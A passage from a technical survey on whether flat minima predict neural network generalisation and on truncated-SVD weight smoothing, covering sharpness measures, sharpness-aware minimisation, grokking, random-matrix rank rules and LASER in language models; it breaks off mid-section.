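| Wide residual network | 5.8 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 86 | 0.95 |
| Wide residual network, no BN | 46.3 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 66 | 0.32 |

The most striking rate is the 1.2% for the plain trace combined with the function norm on ResNet18. The trace alone misorders 55.4% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing, and only 19% of the pairs are candidates. The combined rate is low because the two measures rarely agree, and R² is only 0.48.

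For VGG13, ranking pairs of networks by the finite-scale trace and the function norm where they agree, and guessing at random where they disagree, would get about 23% of all pairs wrong. The path norm alone gets 16.6% wrong. The regression is better evidence that the trace and the function norm complement each other, since R² is 0.97 with both measures but 0.82 and 0.30 with each alone. So a weighted sum of the two ranks many of the pairs on which they disagree correctly, although its weights have to be fitted on networks whose generalisation gaps are already known.

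The contrast with the earlier scores of 0.360 and 0.398 is also smaller than it looks. Those values of tau mean that about 32% and 30% of pairs were in the wrong order, counted over all pairs with the other hyperparameters held fixed. Cheng and colleagues pool all hyperparameters within a collection, so a measure can score better by tracking weight decay, for example. On the four CIFAR-10 collections trained by SGD, the finite-scale trace alone puts only 13% to 21% of pairs in the wrong order. The improvement may come from the larger disturbance and the different networks as much as from dropping the fixed formula.

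The choice of gap probably helps the function norm too. Cheng and colleagues predict the gap in loss, which, unlike the gap in error, depends on how confident the network is in its mistakes. If the second class is correct, outputs of (4, 1, 1) give a cross-entropy loss of 3.1 and outputs of (8, 2, 2) give 6.0. Doubling the outputs doubles the function norm and widens the gap in loss without changing the error. Networks can still differ in this way when the training loss is limited to 0.01. It would be worth repeating the comparison with the gap in error before relying on the function norm to predict accuracy.

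### Bounds for transformers

Most of the networks above are image classifiers, but Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound for small transformers that learn functions of a string of T bits. Each function is a weighted sum of ω parities, where a parity records whether the number of ones among D of the bits is even. D is called the degree and ω the sparsity.

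Their method does not need the trained weights. They build by hand a transformer with two attention layers that computes the function exactly, and prove limits on its norm and its Hessian trace. The trace grows at most in proportion to ωD³. They then assume that the trained network fits its training data perfectly, and that its norm and its sharpness under noise are no larger than those of the hand-built network. Under these assumptions, the hand-built network's norm and trace give a valid bound for the trained one.

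Penalising norm and sharpness during training does not guarantee this assumption, since a learner could lower one and raise the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore checked it on functions of 20 bits with degrees from 1 to 5. The trained networks had about a hundredth of the norm and sharpness of the hand-built ones. The theory also requires that all parities have the same degree and positive weights, that there are no more parities than input bits, and that the transformer has no layer normalisation.

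Their worked example has degree 2, sparsity 10 and a million training strings. At the best noise level, σ = 0.0023, the sharpness term is 0.080 and the norm term is 0.159. A correction for the change in curvature away from the minimum brings the total to 0.327, compared with 1.01 for an earlier bound based on norms alone. They estimate this correction by experiment because the version they can prove is so loose that the bound would need about two billion examples.

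The advantage over the norm-based bound depends on using a low value of Σ, which describes how widely the loss varies between inputs. The norm term is proportional to Σ. Lintilhac and Shaikh measured values between 0.01 and 0.1 and used 0.01. At 0.1, the total would be about 1.1 even without the correction. They also describe the bound as non-vacuous at 8,192 examples, but their published constants give a total of about 1.2 at that size, again without the correction.

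The bound explains differences between tasks better than differences between individual networks. For the parity of all T bits, the bound on the error grows exponentially with T if the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the running parity after each bit, because each step then has degree 2. Two transformers trained on the same function with the same number of examples have the same bound even if they perform very differently on new strings, so the bound cannot be used to choose between them.

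## Where sharpness tracks test error and where it does not

Experiments are needed to show whether measured sharpness ranks real networks correctly by test error, because a bound can only explain why a flat minimum might generalise well. Results since 2016 have differed widely, largely because the studies varied different training settings.

### Small and large batches

Much of the modern interest in sharpness began when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) compared batch sizes in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks, each with both batches of 256 examples and batches of 10% of the training set. Two were fully connected, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and recorded speech (TIMIT). The other four were shallow and deep convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network from five random starts until the loss stopped improving.

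Their sharpness is the largest rise in training loss inside a box around the trained weights, where each weight w may change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). They searched for this rise with ten steps of a standard optimiser, divided it by one plus the training loss, and multiplied by 100. If the training loss is near zero, a value of 100 means the loss rose by about 1. The allowed change grows with the size of the weight, but the added 1 dominates for small weights, so rescaling the weights still changes the result.

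| Network | Test accuracy (%), small batch | Test accuracy (%), large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
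| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six comparisons, the large-batch network is sharper and less accurate than the small-batch one. However, the size of the increase in sharpness is a much poorer guide to how much accuracy is lost. On MNIST, large batches made the network 167 times as sharp and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became 9 times as sharp and lost 3.1 points. Sharpness also doesn't reliably rank networks with different architectures. The deep CIFAR-10 network trained with large batches is the sharpest of the four CIFAR-10 networks, yet it is 7 points more accurate than the flatter of the two shallow ones.

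Batch size affects the number of weight updates as well as sharpness. With 50,000 images, one pass over the data gives 195 updates at a batch size of 256 but 10 at a batch size of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) responded to Keskar and colleagues by attributing the loss of accuracy with large batches to the smaller number of updates. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adapting the number of updates can eliminate this loss. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. This required a learning rate proportional to the batch size, with a lower rate at the start of training.

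Keskar and colleagues tried data augmentation and two modified training methods. These narrowed the gap in test accuracy, but the large-batch minima stayed relatively sharp. The correlation they found holds for the networks they trained, but it comes from varying only batch size, which affects both sharpness and accuracy, so it does not show that sharpness caused the lower accuracy.

### Lowering the top eigenvalue without better accuracy

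Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, 2022) varied ordinary training settings to change the largest Hessian eigenvalue and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. Most of their networks were VGG-11 image classifiers without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy.

With batches of 100, a higher learning rate gave a lower eigenvalue and better test accuracy, as one would expect if flatness helps. With batches of 5,000, a higher learning rate still lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed near 2/η, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with nearly the same eigenvalue.

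Kaur and colleagues then raised batch size and learning rate together, for example from a batch of 100 at a rate of 0.005 to a batch of 500 at 0.025. The eigenvalue fell, but test accuracy stayed about the same. The mismatch between eigenvalue and accuracy was clearer with dropout. In a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, dropout rates of up to 0.2 improved accuracy slightly, but a rate of 0.7 gave a lower eigenvalue and worse accuracy than a rate of 0.1.

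Batch normalisation, by contrast, hardly changed the eigenvalue at a given learning rate, but it improved test accuracy at high learning rates and reduced it at low ones. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already reported something similar for a DenseNet, another convolutional design, on CIFAR-100. Larger batches gave larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues would predict, but regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues and generalise better than unregularised ones.

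These results concern only the top eigenvalue, and Kaur and colleagues warn that the trace might behave differently. The top eigenvalue is also a mediocre guide to when to stop training. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) compared rules for choosing which saved copy of a network's weights to use. The networks were trained on CINIC, an image dataset related to CIFAR, and tested on CIFAR. The copy with the lowest top eigenvalue reached 55.4% accuracy for a residual network and 56.4% for a vision transformer. Another Hessian-based criterion chose earlier copies, which reached 56.9% and 56.8%.

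### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

Most of the evidence up to 2022 came from convolutional networks and small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses about adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks. The strong hypothesis was that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and the weak one was that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too.

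Their main measure lets each weight change by 0.2% of its size for the image models and 0.05% for the language models. They computed it with and without normalising the outputs.

| Networks | What differed between them | Kendall's tau, sharpness against test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | near zero or negative |
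| 72 CLIP models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, training length, weight decay, augmentation | no useful relation on ImageNet, negative on shifted images |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, sharpness-aware minimisation, augmentation, mixup | 0.30 or −0.36 overall, strongly positive within groups |
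| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | the same settings | −0.68 without output normalisation |

The 56 ImageNet models were vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so a good measure had large differences to detect. With normalised outputs, sharpness separated the models that used dropout or stochastic depth (which skips whole layers at random) from those that used neither, but the two groups did not differ in the same way in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. Models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet generalised much better, although they were as sharp or sharper.

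CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of it on ImageNet and on three shifted sets, which contain artistic renditions, sketches and photographs that classifiers often mislabel. On the shifted sets, flatter models consistently did worse. The learning rate is probably the reason. A high rate leads to flatter solutions, but it also overwrites more of the features CLIP learned from its much larger original data set, and those features work better on unusual images.

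The networks in the BERT experiment differed only in random seed. They had nearly equal accuracy on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. But on one part of HANS, a test set on which shortcuts such as relying on shared words give wrong answers, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness did not track this variation. If two rankings of n networks are unrelated, tau has a standard deviation of √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))), which is about 0.10 for 50 networks, so a tau of 0.04 is indistinguishable from zero.

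The CIFAR-10 experiment was closest to the conditions in which earlier studies had found a correlation. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers, kept those with at most 1% training error, and measured sharpness under twelve definitions. Among residual networks with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (training on blends of two images), sharpness tracked test error well. The relation disappeared when the groups were pooled, a case of the Simpson's paradox described earlier. Among the transformers, there was no strong positive relation even within groups, and some networks with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

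Within each group, sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, as the 2/η limit would suggest. Sharpness therefore predicts test error when a higher learning rate helps, as it often does when training residual networks from scratch, and is misleading when a higher rate hurts. Learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay all affect the same gradient noise, so a study that varies all four may appear to provide four independent confirmations when it has mostly tested one effect.

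One reservation is that Andriushchenko and colleagues' main results use disturbances of a fraction of a percent, far smaller than the ones that worked best for Cheng and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues do report similar results for disturbances of other sizes.

### Why no single definition can work everywhere

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a reason to expect such failures, using the diagonal linear network described earlier, where each coefficient is β = uv. Under their assumption about the inputs, the curvature along u is v² and the curvature along v is u². If u = 2 and v = 0.5, these are 0.25 and 4. Adaptive sharpness with the balanced scaling multiplies the first by |u|/|v| = 4 and the second by |v|/|u| = 0.25, so both become 1, which is |β|. Averaging over directions then gives the sum of |β| over all coefficients, and taking the worst direction gives the largest |β|.

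Whether the adaptive trace or the adaptive top eigenvalue suits a task depends on the data, as the earlier comparison of norms showed. Among the 200 models trained on the sparse task, the two could rank the models in opposite orders. Someone who used only the eigenvalue would have concluded that sharper models generalise better.

### Flattest solutions that only memorise

Wen and colleagues found that in some architectures, a network that does not generalise at all can be as flat as any network that fits the training data. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers of weights with ReLU units between them, and the loss is squared error.

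At a perfect fit, the Hessian trace equals twice the average, over the training examples, of the squared length of the gradient of the network's output. If the first layer has biases, that squared length cannot be less than 2√(d + 1). The trace therefore cannot be less than 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. Two very different networks reach this minimum:

- One has a separate unit for each training example, which is active for that example and for no other input. With 100 examples it is right on those 100 inputs and outputs zero on the rest of the roughly one billion possible inputs.
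- The other has four units, one for each combination of the first two values, and is right on every input.

The trace measures how sensitive the output is at each training example, but it does not distinguish a unit that is active for a single example from one that is active for a quarter of all inputs. Removing the biases changes the result, because a ReLU unit without a bias is inactive for −x whenever it is active for x. Each unit is then active for half of all inputs and cannot easily be used for only one example.

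Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the network, each trained with sharpness-aware minimisation on 100 examples of length 30. The normalisation layers are simplified to rescale the signals without subtracting their mean.

| Version of the network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did sharpness-aware minimisation find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
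| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, with a suitable training set | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the network with biases, sharpness-aware minimisation reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes over the data. A change as small as adding biases can therefore reverse the relation between sharpness and test error, at least on this artificial task.

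### Seeking flatness and measuring it

"Flat minima generalise better" can mean that changing training to seek flat minima lowers test error, or that among trained networks, those with lower sharpness have lower test error. Evidence for either claim is often presented as evidence for both, but one can be true without the other.

In the network with layer normalisation, sharpness-aware minimisation found a solution that generalises, although a solution with the same Hessian trace that only memorises also exists. The training method must therefore do something besides reducing the trace. Wen and colleagues leave open what that is.

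Flatness can also increase without improving accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues trained VGG-11 with sharpness-aware minimisation in small batches, a larger radius ρ lowered the top eigenvalue and improved accuracy. In large batches, the eigenvalue still fell but accuracy dropped slightly. With batch normalisation, a larger radius improved accuracy at both batch sizes, although that result comes from one run per setting.

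Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied the radius more systematically. They derived a limit on the top eigenvalue of any minimum at which the method can settle:

λ ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

Here b is the batch size, η is the learning rate and Γ caps the length of the gradient. If Γ stays fixed, doubling the radius lowers the limit by 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%. The derivation assumes a squared loss and weights close to a minimum with zero loss.

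They then trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 across two architectures, five batch sizes and five learning rates. A larger radius was consistently associated with a smaller eigenvalue, but test accuracy could fall once the radius became too large. Choosing the flattest network from such a collection can therefore select one trained with too large a radius.

Sharpness-aware minimisation is worth trying as a training method, and held-out accuracy is the way to judge it. Its success is weak evidence that sharpness can rank networks trained by other methods.

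### Delayed generalisation

Grokking occurs on some small tasks when a network fits its training examples early, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalise. The network first memorises the data and later learns the rule, so one can compare the sharpness of the two solutions with the architecture and data held fixed.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo a prime. They tracked relative flatness, a measure from Petzka and colleagues in which a larger value means a sharper minimum. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised the training data, then dropped steeply as the network began to generalise.

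They then added a term to the training loss that rewards sharpness. With this term, a residual network on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% validation accuracy instead of 78%, and a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet reached 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the term partway through training and applied standard regularisation, accuracy recovered, and relative flatness on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that flatness may be necessary for generalisation, but that encouraging it beyond what ordinary training produces brings little improvement.

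An experiment that pushes training towards sharp solutions cannot by itself show that flatness is necessary for generalisation, because the added loss term may interfere with learning in other ways. Han and colleagues note that their term conflicts with cross-entropy. Harwani (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, pushing small transformers towards flat solutions. The models learned addition modulo 97 or 113 from 30% of the possible pairs, with or without weight decay and with or without sharpness-aware minimisation.

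None of the 180 runs with sharpness-aware minimisation alone generalised, nor did any of the 20 runs without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99% generalised. The table gives averages for a one-layer transformer and addition modulo 97.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Validation accuracy (%) | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 26 | 0.0017 | 27 |
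| Sharpness-aware, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34 | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9 | 0.16 | 15 |
| Sharpness-aware, ρ = 1, with weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100 | 0.73 | 741 |

The networks that failed to generalise are the flattest, with an eigenvalue many thousands of times smaller than that of the others. Part of this difference probably comes from the effect of confidence on curvature described earlier, which weight decay limits. Harwani measured the networks at the end of training, so the table doesn't show how they would rank at equal training loss. It does show that choosing networks by uncorrected curvature or relative flatness can favour those that failed to generalise.

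Relative flatness was also inconsistent. Compared with no regularisation, weight decay lowered it in one-layer transformers, in line with Han and colleagues, but made it hundreds or thousands of times higher in two-layer transformers, even though most of those runs generalised.

Harwani uses the same toy problem as Wen and colleagues to explain why weight decay succeeds where flatness fails. With inputs of length 30, 100 training examples and all units at the same scale, the memorising network and the four-unit network both have a Hessian trace of 32 (for a loss with an extra factor of one half), but their squared weight norms are 87,200 and 16 respectively. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the four-unit network, while a penalty on the trace does not distinguish between the two networks. This agrees with the earlier finding that sharpness needs to be considered alongside a measure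 of complexity. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that some observed links between flatness and generalisation may come from a norm, because in certain matrix problems the flattest solutions are also those with the smallest sum of singular values.

Seeking flatness did help once weight decay was present. In the one-layer transformers, adding sharpness-aware minimisation cut the passes over the data needed to generalise by a factor of up to four. In theory, this is because a memorising solution with low weight norm can be stable under gradient descent but unstable under sharpness-aware minimisation, so training escapes it sooner. In the two-layer transformers the factor was at most about two, and the extra gradient computation at every step roughly cancels that gain.

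### Training-set size, new definitions and language models

Training on more data tends to raise the top eigenvalue even though it usually improves generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST and compared them all on the training loss of the smallest set, 600 images. The networks trained on more data also sat at minima of that loss, but their low-loss regions were much smaller, so the networks that generalised better were the sharper ones. Ordinary training on 600 images never finds these minima because their regions are so small. Adding data removes the large low-loss regions around poor solutions. Sharpness is not comparable across training-set sizes, whether each network is measured on its own training set or all are measured on a shared subset.

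Some recent work finds a positive relation. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula that closely tracks the top eigenvalue without an iterative computation. About 90% of the solutions in its experiments had low values, and the remaining outliers had heavily distorted decision boundaries. The formula's value was associated with the test F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Sharpness may well be better suited to detecting a few badly distorted solutions than to ranking good ones, which is harder. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another definition and reports a strong correlation with generalisation. It attributes the earlier negative results mainly to sharp networks that generalise well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that such networks are not just artificial constructions,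 since sharper solutions can appear when training improves generalisation and reliability.

There is little evidence for language models, and it comes from models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Besides the 50 BERT models, Han and colleagues tested only small pre-trained language models and leave large ones as an open question. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that hardly anyone has studied the correlation between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a large model by training small added matrices. A method that improves fine-tuning by seeking flat minima would support the claim that training for flatness helps, but it would not test whether measured sharpness predicts test error.

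Sharpness may still be useful for monitoring a run. Liu and Gurevych studied gradual unfreezing, which trains the top layers first and adds the lower ones step by step. They found that sharpness may not directly predict accuracy on shifted data, but the way it changes early in training can indicate when to end gradual unfreezing. With the best timing, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images rose by 2.7 points on one collection and 4.3 on another.

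### When to expect a useful correlation

Sharpness has the best chance of ranking networks correctly under the following conditions:

- The networks share an architecture and a training set, including the number of examples.
- Training brought all of them to the same low loss, or the measure corrects for confidence.
- They differ mainly in learning rate or in small batch sizes, and a higher learning rate is known to help on the task.
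- Augmentation, mixup and dropout are the same for all of them, or the comparison stays within groups that share these settings.
- They are convolutional networks trained from scratch, not transformers or fine-tuned models.
- The test data come from the same source as the training data.
- The disturbance scales with the size of each weight, and the collection includes a range of disturbance sizes.

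Even then, a small trial is worthwhile. It uses networks from the collection whose test error is known, and compares the tau for sharpness within each group with the tau from ranking the same networks by learning rate. For two unrelated rankings of ten networks, tau has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a tau of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. With thirty networks, the standard deviation is 0.13. If sharpness does not beat the learning rate, there is little reason to compute it for the remaining networks.

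## Smoothing the weights by truncated SVD and reading the result

SVD smoothing makes one large change to the weights, whereas sharpness measures the effect of small changes. Smoothing is based on the idea that training stores general rules in a few large singular values and details of individual examples in smaller ones.

### The procedure

1. Measure the trained network's accuracy on a fixed set of unaltered training examples, with dropout off and batch normalisation in evaluation mode.
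2. Compute the SVD of each weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ.
3. Choose a rank k, using the same rule for every network in the comparison.
4. Set every singular value after the k-th to zero and multiply the three factors back together. The result has the same shape as W and takes its place in the network.
5. Leave the biases and normalisation parameters alone, and do not retrain.
6. Measure the accuracy again on the same examples.

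Only steps 1 and 6 need data, which are labelled training examples. The score is either the accuracy after smoothing or the drop in accuracy. The two scores rank networks almost identically if all the networks start near 100% accuracy.

Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.5. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, 100 + 25 + 1 + 0.25 = 126.25. Truncating the matrix to rank 2 keeps 125 of this total, or 99.0%. The Frobenius error, which is the distance between the original and truncated matrices, is √(1 + 0.25), about 1.12.

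A small error in a weight matrix can cause a large error in the layer's output. Suppose the matrix is diag(10, 1) and its typical input is (0.1, 5), which gives the output (1, 5). Truncating to rank 1 keeps 99% of the matrix's squared size but changes the output to (1, 0), which removes 96% of the output's squared size. Singular values measure how strongly a layer amplifies each direction, but not how much signal arrives along it, so the accuracy of the smoothed network has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the singular values alone.

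Smoothing takes one SVD per matrix and two forward passes over the training examples, whereas a 20-step search for worst-case sharpness takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes. Each further rank adds one forward pass, so trying ten is still quick. Several ranks are worth trying because every network keeps nearly all its accuracy at a high rank and falls to chance at a very low one, so only the ranks in between separate the networks. Running the code at full rank is a good test, since the accuracy must not change.

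### Laying out a convolution as a matrix

A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, indexed by output channel, input channel, filter height and filter width. The SVD applies to matrices, so one must first reshape the array into a matrix. The table gives three ways to do this for a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters.

| Layout | Resulting matrices | Highest possible rank | Rank after keeping 25% |
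|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for each position in the filter | nine of 128 × 64 | 64 each | 16 each |
| One row for each output channel | one of 128 × 576 | 128 | 32 |
| Filter height joined to output channels, width to input channels | one of 384 × 192 | 192 | 48 |

Each of the three layouts groups the weights into different components, so truncation gives a different smoothed network for each. Martin and Mahoney use one matrix for each filter position. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) warn against layouts that make the matrix too small, and the sizes they list fit the last layout in the table.

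The layout can affect how well a measure predicts test accuracy. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) compared two layouts on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and found one considerably more predictive. That comparison used a measure computed from the weights alone, but there is no reason to expect smoothing to be unaffected, so any report of a smoothing result should state the layout. The choice makes no difference for layers with 1 × 1 filters, because all three layouts are the same.

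### Rules for choosing the rank

The simplest rule for choosing the rank keeps a fixed fraction of the singular values, such as the largest 20%. Another keeps the fewest singular values whose squares add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 99%. In the example with four singular values, a 50% fraction and a 99% share both give rank 2, but the two rules usually give different ranks for larger matrices.

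A third rule uses random matrix theory to choose which singular values to keep. If an n × m matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and nearly all of them lie below s(√n + √m). For a 512 × 512 matrix with s = 0.02, this upper edge is 0.02 × (22.63 + 22.63) = 0.905. The rule treats singular values below the edge as noise left over from the random initial weights and keeps the rest.

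The table applies these rules to an invented 512 × 512 layer with ten learned components, each with singular value 5. The other 502 singular values are those of random noise with s = 0.02.

| Rule | Components kept, of 512 | Noise components among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the singular values | 102 | 92 |
| 90% of the squared size | about 150 | about 140 |
| 99% of the squared size | about 340 | about 330 |
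| Above the random edge, 0.905 | 10 | 0 |

The share rule performs badly here because the 502 noise components, though individually small, together hold 29% of the squared size. Reaching a high share therefore requires keeping most of them.

To calculate the random edge, one must estimate s. The standard deviation of all the entries is too high because the learned components contribute to it. In the invented layer it is 0.037 instead of 0.02, which moves the edge from 0.905 to 1.66. Truncation would then remove any learned component with a singular value between those two numbers. Better methods estimate s from the bulk of small singular values. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two of them, bulk eigenvalue matching analysis and Gaussian broadening, which smooths the histogram of singular values before fitting the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Nishikawa and colleagues also raise the edge slightly,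 because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates. With their settings, this correction moves the edge from 0.905 to about 0.907, which hardly matters at this size.

The two estimates gave similar ranks. For the first layer of a fully connected network, which has 1,024 singular values, the ranks were 51 and 47 after training on handwritten digits (MNIST), and 226 and 260 after training on CIFAR-10. Keeping a fixed 20% of the singular values would give a rank of 205 in both cases, about four times the estimated ranks for MNIST. Truncating every layer of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave 76.3% accuracy with either estimate.

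Nishikawa and colleagues chose networks whose singular values fit the random-matrix picture. In larger networks, the spectrum often falls off gradually, without a clear boundary between noise and signal. A fourth rule may suit these networks better. It fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the larger dimension of W, and keeps the eigenvalues above the point where the power law starts. Martin and Mahoney compare choosing this point to choosing a rank. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to the singular value √(Nλ), so with N = 512, a tail that starts at 0.01 means keeping the singular values above 2.26.

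In a well-trained layer of VGG16, the best starting point for the power-law fit lay near the peak of the distribution, so this rule would keep many components. In some poorly trained layers, however, Martin and Mahoney found that a broad range of starting points fitted about equally badly, so the rule could give two nearly identical networks very different ranks. According to their software's documentation, a power-law fit needs at least 50 eigenvalues to make sense, which rules out small layers.

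One can also choose the rank by the resulting accuracy, for example by finding the lowest rank at which a network keeps 95% training accuracy. That rank is then the measure, and a lower one suggests a simpler network. Choosing the rank by accuracy on held-out examples can improve a network, but a data-dependent measure is meant to work without held-out data.

### Noise in the components that remain

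Noise also distorts the components that truncation keeps. For a square n × n matrix, let u = s√n, which is 0.4525 in the example above. A learned component of size θu appears in the trained matrix with singular value (θ + 1/θ)u if θ > 1. A learned component of 0.905 therefore appears as 1.13, while one of 5 is almost unchanged at 5.04. Any component smaller than 0.4525 is lost in the noise, and no threshold can recover it.

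The singular vectors are also distorted. Nishikawa and colleagues planted components of size 3 and 2, in units of the noise level, in 100 × 200 random matrices. The squared cosine between the planted and recovered directions, which is 1 when they agree perfectly, averaged 0.940 for the larger component and 0.859 for the smaller. They used the squared cosine to build a score that estimates how closely the directions of a truncated matrix match those of the hidden signal.

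The score followed test accuracy as the rank of one layer varied, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. Each correlation compares versions of the same network with that layer at different ranks. These results support the random-matrix picture, but they do not show that smoothing can order separately trained networks by test accuracy.

### Deleting singular values from networks with noisy labels

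Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) give the most direct evidence on what truncation removes, in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after shuffling some of the labels. A network can fit a shuffled label only by memorising that image, so the experiment controls the amount of memorisation.

They began by testing which singular vectors look random. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on correct labels, the vectors with singular values above 2.3, 14.3% of the total, did not look random. A Marchenko–Pastur fit put the edge at about 2, close to the 1.93 that the formula gives for that layer's initial weights.

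Then they set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and recorded the accuracy. In a convolutional layer of a small network trained on correct labels, training accuracy stayed steady until about 90% of the singular values had been removed. When all labels were random, it dropped sharply after 30% had been removed. The large singular values encoded the general rule, while the memorised labels depended mostly on intermediate ones.

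This is what SVD smoothing needs to work as a predictor, since the network that had only memorised its training data lost its training accuracy much earlier. But as with the Fisher-Rao norm, being able to separate networks trained on random labels from those trained on real ones does not guarantee that the method can rank networks that all learned real patterns.

The same experiment is evidence against treating the random edge as the boundary of useful information. Training accuracy on noisy labels depended on the components with intermediate singular values, even though their singular vectors looked random. Cutting at the random edge removes these components, so it may work well for detecting memorisation but may remove too much if the aim is to compress a network without changing its behaviour.

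Removing singular values also improved test accuracy when the labels were noisy. With 40% noise, removing about 90% of the singular values from all hidden layers raised accuracy by up to 2.5 points. When Staats and colleagues also lowered the remaining singular values, to undo the upward shift that noise causes, the gain was up to 6 points. With 20% noise, the two steps together raised accuracy by about 1 point on average. They used 2,000 held-out images to choose how many values to remove and measured the gain on 8,000 others.

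Smoothing failed to help in two cases. Networks trained for much longer than they needed to fit their data did not improve, and their test accuracy began to fall after fewer singular values were removed. Staats and colleagues suggest that rule and noise had mixed across the spectrum, leaving no boundary between them. VGG19, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, gained 0.3 points on the images used to choose the cutoff and nothing on the test images. Long training and large models are common in practice, so the method is more limited than its successes on a small network might suggest.

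Compression results for simple tasks are consistent with this. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) describes a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 units in its first layer. Keeping only the 60 largest singular values of that layer left test accuracy at 98%. The truncated matrix can be stored as two factors containing 107,040 numbers in total, instead of 784,000. The procedure is cautious because each step sets only a portion of the singular values below the random edge to zero, for instance a tenth.

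### Layer-selective rank reduction

Sharma, Ash and Misra found in *The Truth Is in There* that truncating a single weight matrix in a language model can raise accuracy by a large amount. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), has three settings: the type of weight matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the full rank to keep. They searched for the best settings on 20% of a data set and reported accuracy on the other 80%.

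The main model in the LASER experiments was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%, and truncating several layers raised it to 29.2%. The improvement was mostly on questions about facts that appear rarely in the training data.

To see what the removed components contained, they rebuilt the matrix from those components alone. The model then tended to answer with common words such as "the", or with a wrong answer of the right type, such as another nationality. They suggest that the components with small singular values conflict with the rest, and that the full matrix produces a vague compromise.

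Several results in the same paper show that small singular values can matter:

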